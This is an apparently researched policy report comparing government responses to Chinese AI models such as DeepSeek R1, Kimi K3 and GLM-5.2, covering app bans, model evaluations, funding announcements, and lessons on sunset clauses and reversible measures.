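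On 31 January, Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, under 2019 principles that restrict products judged dangerous to the island's information security. The Chinese government claims Taiwan's territory, so Taiwanese officials had good reason to act on less suspicion than Australian officials.

The Czech Republic waited until July to act, by which time its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, had analysed the app and gathered classified and unclassified information from partners. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) describes an app that sent some device data without encryption, used outdated encryption for other data, and had flaws that could let attackers steal passwords. It adds that Chinese hackers had been attacking a foreign ministry network since 2022. Under the Czech Cyber Security Act,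 operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems must rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and take account of it. The government banned DeepSeek's products in state administration the day before NÚKIB published the warning, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*.

NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, exempted security research and open-source DeepSeek models that run locally and cannot reach the company's servers. Luxembourg's data protection authority had been less careful in February, when it advised people not to install the model's files at all. Its stated concern was the data that users enter in prompts, but an isolated copy does not send that data to anyone.

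One of NÚKIB's arguments is weak. The agency listed ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek and inferred that each had identified the risk objectively. But India is on the list, and its 29 January warning to finance ministry staff covered all AI tools on office computers, naming ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek. Governments were also watching one another. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*, Belgium's federal ban was preventive and followed similar restrictions elsewhere. That entry dates the ban to September 2025, though Christakis and Raj put it in February. September is more likely, because Belgium is missing from NÚKIB's list of countries that had acted by April. If some governments copied others, the list is much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations would be.

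NÚKIB later widened its focus from one company to a general risk, as Australia did. According to the website Security Careers Help, its warning of 3 September 2025 covered technology, including cameras and solar inverters, that sends data to China or can be controlled remotely from there.

India took advantage of the difference between DeepSeek's service and its model weights. Within days of the finance ministry's warning, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, proposed running the model on Indian servers after security checks, so that Indian developers could use it without sending data to China. Two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court for a complete ban in February, and in October the court was still asking the government how it planned to address the risks.

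Rules written for R1 fit Kimi K3 less well, because few organisations can run so large a model themselves. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer K3 on their clouds in return for up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to VOA Chinese's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Data sent to K3 on an American company's servers would not go to Moonshot, but an exemption for local use, like Victoria's, would probably not cover this arrangement. Australia's certified-hosting test suits it better.

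### Did the restrictions reduce the use of DeepSeek?

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation held DeepSeek back in the West and failed everywhere else. They cite estimates by Microsoft, a competitor, that put DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, with low shares in Europe and North America. They also cite CAISI's finding that downloads of its models rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1.

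Neither figure is a good measure of whether the restrictions worked. Europeans could easily use ChatGPT or Gemini, and many would have done so without any ban, whereas American services were hard to get in Belarus and Russia. The 960 per cent figure is based on downloads of weights from Hugging Face, which most of these restrictions did not cover. A download by a developer in Kenya, for example, does not show that a regulator failed to keep Italians' data from reaching China. The bans on official devices were not meant to reduce DeepSeek's popularity.

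Britain's National Cyber Security Centre left the public to make a "personal choice" about using DeepSeek and warned that data would go to China. Some departments, such as the Department for Work and Pensions, banned the app for their staff. It might have been useful to compare British use of DeepSeek with use in similar countries that acted more firmly, but nobody appears to have done so.

### New spending and older plans

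The largest funding announcements came in Europe. On 9 February 2025, the day before an international AI summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, which aimed to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories.

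Little of this was new public money. The French total was mainly private and foreign investment, with large commitments from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the InvestAI total, and the Commission said its own first contribution would come from existing EU programmes. The summit had been scheduled since 2024, and the EU had already chosen seven sites for smaller "AI factories" in December. Macron compared the French sum to Stargate, which American companies had announced before the alarm over R1.

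India's cabinet had approved its funding even earlier, in March 2024, when it gave the IndiaAI Mission a budget of about $1.25 billion for chips, Indian-made models and training. On 30 January 2025, three days after the market fall, Vaishnaw invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, but the mission had included such models from the beginning.

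South Korea probably changed its plans the most. It had announced a national AI computing centre in 2024, and in February 2025 it said it would obtain 10,000 advanced chips within the year. A supplementary budget that May provided about 1.5 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, for chips. The shock seems to have brought forward a purchase that officials already wanted to make, though the budget was also meant to support a weak economy. This is easier to defend than starting a new programme in a panic, because the government had already decided what the chips were for.

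### China after ChatGPT

Chinese officials had to respond to a foreign release when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI did not offer it in China, so they had to decide how to treat the Chinese imitations that would follow. They could model their rules on the regulations on "deep synthesis" (text, images and sound that AI generates or alters) that China's internet regulator and two ministries had adopted five days before the launch.

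China's regulator published draft rules on generative AI for comment on 11 April 2023. The draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and covered research and development as well as finished products. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. It asked companies to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data, and exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. As in Australia and the Czech Republic, the final rules focused on services offered to the public and left other uses of a model alone.

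The final version suited Beijing's aims better than the draft because it let the government keep control over what chatbots tell the public while giving laboratories room to catch up. Opponents of the censorship will not call it a good policy, but the consultation corrected an excess in the draft within four months.

ChatGPT also set off a rush of investment in China. Beijing's city government promised in February 2023 to back companies that built rivals to it, and in April the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI. China had wanted to lead in AI since at least its 2017 plan, so the shock mostly redirected an existing ambition towards language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and private money may have mattered more than state money.

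### The cases compared

The delay in this table runs from the release of R1 on 20 January 2025 or, for China, from the launch of ChatGPT.

| Government | Main measure | Delay | Legal basis | Main risk addressed | Running weights locally | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Warning against all AI tools on finance ministry computers | 9 days | Internal circular | Leaks of official data | Minister proposed hosting the model in India | Court case pending in October 2025 |
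| Italy | Ban on processing Italians' data | 10 days | GDPR | Privacy | Not covered | Still in force a year later |
| Taiwan | Ban in public bodies and critical infrastructure | 11 days | Principles of 2019 | Espionage | Not clear | None known |
| Australia | Ban on official systems | 15 days | Security framework | Foreign access to official data | Exempt in Victoria | General standard, October 2025 |
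| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads | 26 days | Privacy law, by recommendation | Privacy | Not covered | Lifted on conditions, April 2025 |
| Czech Republic | Formal threat warning | 171 days | Cyber Security Act | Espionage and insecure software | Exempt if isolated | Wider warning, September 2025 |
| China | Rules on public generative AI services | 225 days | New regulation | Political control of content | Exempt if not offered to the public | Draft softened before adoption |

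How quickly governments acted did not depend much on how serious the threat was. Those that acted within about two weeks already had the power they needed, and the fastest, India, only had to send a circular to its own staff. The Czech agency took five months but published much more evidence for its decision. Czech officials could have typed confidential material into the app during that time, so a quick temporary ban followed by the same analysis would have been better than either alone.

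Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of a country's laws from that of its relations with China. Taiwan and the Czech Republic were worried about Chinese intelligence services, while the Italian and South Korean regulators were enforcing privacy rules that apply to any company. The sample also overrepresents governments that acted, since officials who decided that existing rules were enough for DeepSeek would seldom have announced it.

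## Expert testing, advance planning and expiry dates as aids to better decisions

Australia acted on DeepSeek quickly but published little analysis, while the Czech Republic acted slowly and published a good deal. Governments might act both quickly and carefully if they had testing centres already able to examine a model, plans drafted in advance, laws that lapse unless legislators renew them, and measures that are easy to undo. No experiment has compared governments that had these aids with similar ones that did not. The evidence consists of a few rough comparisons, some single cases and a lot of informed opinion.

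### Testing centres

CAISI and its British counterpart can test an open-weight model without the developer's help by downloading the weights and running them on their own machines. In assessing Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI first reproduced the company's scores on two public tests to check that it had set the model up properly. It then corrected Zhipu's claim that the model's coding ability lay between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which few ministries could have done themselves. On CAISI's private test of translating code between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

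The scores depend partly on how testers set up a model. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu supplies. CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals in place. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals, so the results understate how much help a determined criminal could get from the model.

A bigger limit for policy is that tests of a finished model cannot reveal which chips trained it, whether its developer copied a rival, or where an app sends its users' data. Those questions prompted the proposed Entity List entry for DeepSeek, the White House's accusations against Moonshot and the app bans on official devices.

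CAISI has become much faster:

| Model | Released | Evaluation published | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Ability, censorship, adoption |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Ability, hacking, security, safeguards |
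| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Hacking and related safeguards |

Some of the gain came from testing less. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. That was a sensible trade-off, since hacking was one of the main arguments for a ban that week. Publication can also take time. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, but its parent agency, NIST (2026), did not release it until 17 July, a day after K3 came out. UK AISI had measured the hacking gap in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but published its first analysis only after GLM-5.2 came out. Ministers may have seen the earlier results, but legislators and journalists could not use them.

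It is hard to find a binding decision that any of these evaluations changed. Agencies banned DeepSeek's app months before CAISI published anything. Congress banned DeepSeek from Pentagon systems eleven weeks after CAISI's report, which strengthened the case for a ban, but committee leaders had been asking for one since January. The White House accusations that Stan reported came a day before the joint test of K3 and concerned chips and copying, which the test did not cover.

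Policymakers and analysts have mostly used the evaluations to support arguments. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited NIST's finding that a Zhipu model was the best open-weight model yet at hacking. Test results also stay in use after the models they describe are out of date. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a June 2026 study from the think tank CNAS had used CAISI's figure for how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents. By then the figure was more than eight months old, and DeepSeek had a newer model.

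A reassuring test result can also mislead. K3 was far behind at hacking in July, but Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, and by September an American developer was warning that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks. CNAS (2026) therefore recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. By that standard, K3's one completed attack on the simulated company network already deserved some concern.

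The other danger is political pressure. CAISI answers to Howard Lutnick, and a centre will find it harder to publish a result that differs from the one its minister wants.

### Noticing earlier

Testing begins only after someone decides that a model matters. In *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington*, Chau (2025) argued that common knowledge among AI researchers takes about two years to reach Washington. "At no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in his newsletter, From the New World. He recalled that everything changed in late January 2025 except the policy talking points, which remained export controls and infrastructure. His account supports two hypotheses: that policymakers had neglected the subject, and that the shock mainly gave them a new reason to repeat their existing positions.

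This is one insider's recollection, and Chau, who founded an AI start-up, was promoting a remedy, more funding for the parts of American AI that lack it. Two years is also too long for DeepSeek, as he partly concedes when he says the news arrived faster than he expected. V3's cost figures had been public for only a month. Washington was also paying some attention to Chinese AI companies, since the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List the week before R1 came out. A researcher could check the rest of his account by counting mentions of DeepSeek in hearings and agency reports from 2024.

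Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution shared his concern, calling the episode a "near miss" and saying that everyone should worry that it had surprised the government. The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated DeepSeek and, according to HSToday, advised the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise". CNAS wanted regular published assessments of the national security risks of advanced Chinese systems, and its list of seven major developers included Moonshot a month before K3's release. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its standing duties, according to NIST, now include assessing the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

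Regular monitoring would pick up models that never make headlines. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 and that it advanced the open-weight frontier. Yet in its first month it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had. An official who relied on the news to identify important models could easily have missed it and been less prepared for its successor.

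But monitoring does not guarantee accurate forecasts or government attention. American intelligence agencies watched Soviet rockets continuously, but their forecasts stayed wrong for almost four years because the agencies lacked good photographs. And if Jones and Baumgartner are right about how little attention governments have to spare, even an excellent monthly bulletin on Chinese AI could go unread until the next shock.

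### Plans made in advance

The governments that moved fastest on DeepSeek already had the legal power they needed, which gives some support to advance planning. CAISI could test K3 in a week because it already had the tasks, the staff and the order to test Chinese models. In both cases officials had prepared the means to act or investigate, and could still decide what to do once they saw the model.

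The four proposals that officials had shelved in 2025 and revived after K3 were decisions prepared in advance, which are riskier. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, warns in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that legislators in a crisis reach for "off-the-rack solutions often poorly fashioned to the problem at hand". Her subject is banking, but the description fits the plan to use the Entity List, which restricts exports, to keep Americans from using Chinese models.

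Drafts also leak. Within about a day of Axios's story on the revived bans, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) relayed it to readers of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, citing experts who called it a sign that America feared losing its technological dominance. This gave Beijing a propaganda gain even though Washington did not impose the ban.

As a safeguard, each draft could specify the evidence that would justify using it. For instance, a restriction on open-weight models might apply only if testers found that a model could write complete software attacks unaided. K3 would not have met this condition on the July test results, but Zhipu's model probably would have in September.

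*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that might help officials re-examine an old draft. It scores how strongly a proposal emphasises aims such as national security, industrial policy or civil rights. An official could use it to see whether a draft about data privacy had been revived as a plan for stopping hackers. But the scores do not measure whether the policy would work.

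### Expiry dates and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Romano's "iron law" of financial regulation holds that Congress passes major financial laws in crises, when it knows little about what went wrong. It adopts ready-made solutions, which turn out to have flaws because markets keep changing. Checks and balances then make the laws hard to amend or repeal, so regulation accumulates. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano accuses Congress of acting in a way "seemingly oblivious to the cost and consequences".

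Her main remedy is the sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains that she would combine it with an automatic review and apply both to the regulations and the statute. Legislators would reconsider the law in calmer conditions and with better information. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, add that sunset clauses suit a field where the regulated companies keep innovating. AI chips are such a field, since Nvidia redesigned its products to fit under the 2022 limits.

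Romano was an early critic of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act created a board to oversee auditors and made public companies pay auditors to report on their internal controls, the procedures that guard against theft and fraud. Companies complained loudly about the expense.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had no general expiry date, but officials still loosened it. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes how the board relaxed its auditing standard in 2007. Most respondents to a large official survey said the changes had cut costs by 25 per cent or more a year. Regulators repeatedly postponed the audit requirement for companies worth less than $75 million, until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Congress had delegated the details to a board that could revise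 them, and that flexibility achieved part of what Romano wants from expiry dates.

Coates and Srinivasan found the research on the act's net effect inconclusive, so it is still uncertain whether the law was good on balance. Audit fees are easy to add up, but the frauds the act prevented and the risks it made companies too cautious to take are much harder to estimate.

Coates was more positive when he testified to Congress eleven years later, in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025). After inflation, audit fees had stayed nearly flat from 2012 to 2021. Companies corrected their published accounts more often at first, as audits improved, and then less often. In a 2005 survey, 83 per cent of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the act had raised investors' confidence, though only 33 per cent thought it had reduced fraud. Coates knows the subject well, but he has also advised the audit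 board and served as the top lawyer at the agency that supervises it. He argues that the record number of companies that went public in 2021 disproves the claim that the act discouraged them. This argument is weak, because even more might have done so without the act, and his own earlier review had called the evidence on this point unclear.

The case therefore doesn't establish that laws passed in a panic are bad. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) observes that the critics treat the conditions in which Congress passes financial laws as evidence that the laws are defective. But years of deliberation don't guarantee a good law, and a hasty one can do good, as the National Defense Education Act probably did.

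It is also unclear whether an expiry date would have improved Sarbanes-Oxley. If the act had been set to lapse after five years, Congress would have had to vote on renewing it in 2007, when companies had paid the highest costs and the cheaper standard was new. Congress might have abandoned the law just as it was becoming affordable. Romano's argument rests on a historical pattern and reasoning about incentives. Stronger evidence would compare laws that had expiry dates with similar laws that did not.

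In AI policy, her remedy addresses a problem that Washington has seldom had. Most American measures on chips since R1 were executive decisions, and officials undid several of them within months. The clearest exception is the Pentagon ban. That statute names DeepSeek, and it was already too narrow when K3 appeared. A mandatory review after a year or two would give Congress a chance to replace the company's name with a description of the risk.

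An automatic end date would be more dangerous for export controls. Chinese buyers stockpiled memory chips in the months before the December 2024 restrictions, and they could just as easily plan around a scheduled end date. Beijing could also demand non-renewal in trade talks. A fixed review without automatic expiry would avoid most of these problems, though officials might renew the rule each time without examining it.

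### Measures that are easy to undo

South Korea's suspension of new DeepSeek downloads is the best example in favour of reversible measures, because the regulator lifted it once the company had fixed most of the faults. The US government also lifted its H20 ban, but without any new evidence about the chip. Easily reversed measures help governments correct mistakes, but they make it just as easy to abandon a sound policy under pressure.

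Coates and Srinivasan warn of "unnecessarily costly oscillation" in financial law but do not estimate its cost. For chips, the visible costs include Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-off on the H20. Dropping the diffusion rule without a replacement left foreign governments with no rule to plan around, and nobody appears to have estimated what that uncertainty cost them.

Even if a government can easily lift a ban, companies may find it expensive to undo the changes they made to comply. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told House investigators it could take six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. If Washington banned such models and lifted the ban after three months, DoorDash could have done half the work for nothing. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and Airbnb used one to summarise about 250,000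 customer support cases and calls a day.

Officials can't weigh such costs if they don't know which companies use which models. Spending figures would not have shown that these two companies used Chinese models, because they had paid the developers nothing. Coates argues that disclosure laws reduce overreaction, because the public demands harsher rules when misconduct has taken place out of sight. That is an opinion rather than a finding, but it gives some support to the disclosure rule the administration was discussing in November. The rule would also show officials what a ban would disrupt.

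Some decisions can't be reversed by changing the law. Washington can grant a withheld export licence next year, but it can't take back a chip that has reached a Chinese data centre. That is a reason to pause sales while officials investigate, though customers may switch to Huawei in the meantime and not come back.

### The case for speed

The House chairmen think that precision has been the more harmful habit. Besides Huawei and ZTE, their report cites the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose cheap drones spread to federal agencies, police forces and power grid operators before the government moved to restrict new foreign drone models in December 2025. The chairmen write that in all these cases the warning came early and the response "came far too late."

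Their argument has a respectable theory behind it, the Collingridge dilemma. As Carvão and colleagues describe it, a government can easily steer a new technology while its effects are still uncertain, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Delay also helped DeepSeek. A month after R1's release, the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concluded that the company had used "gaps and lags" in the export controls to get its chips.

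However, the chairmen chose cases in which the warning was right. The bomber gap, the missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation project also prompted early warnings, and in those cases a slower response would have saved money. Officials cannot learn from either list how often such warnings are right.

Careful testing didn't cause the delays over the H800 and the DeepSeek listing, either. In both cases officials had already reached their conclusion, so faster testing would not have helped.

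How long to wait depends on how much would be lost by waiting. The hypothetical official described earlier put the chance that a rival was close behind at 56 per cent. For this official, chip controls would cost 4 and, if the rival really was close, bring a benefit of 8. Some further invented numbers extend the example: a reliable test would settle the question but take long enough to lose a quarter of the benefit, and temporary controls that turned out to be unnecessary would cost 1.

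| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Permanent controls now | 0.56 × 8 − 4 ≈ 0.5 |
| Wait for the test, then act only if the rival is close | 0.56 × (6 − 4) ≈ 1.1 |
| Temporary controls now, lifted if the rival is not close | 0.56 × (8 − 4) − 0.44 × 1 ≈ 1.8 |

Waiting is better than permanent controls unless the delay removes more than about 39 per cent of the benefit, so the chairmen would be right about a threat that moved that fast. Temporary controls do best here because a mistake does little harm. If the loss from an unnecessary temporary measure were more than about 2.5, waiting would be better. The loss from a short pause in new chip licences might well be below that threshold, but the loss from a ban on models that companies have already built into their products probably would not be.

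The calculation also assumes that officials base their decision to lift or keep the controls on the test, but Washington did not decide to lift the H20 ban that way.
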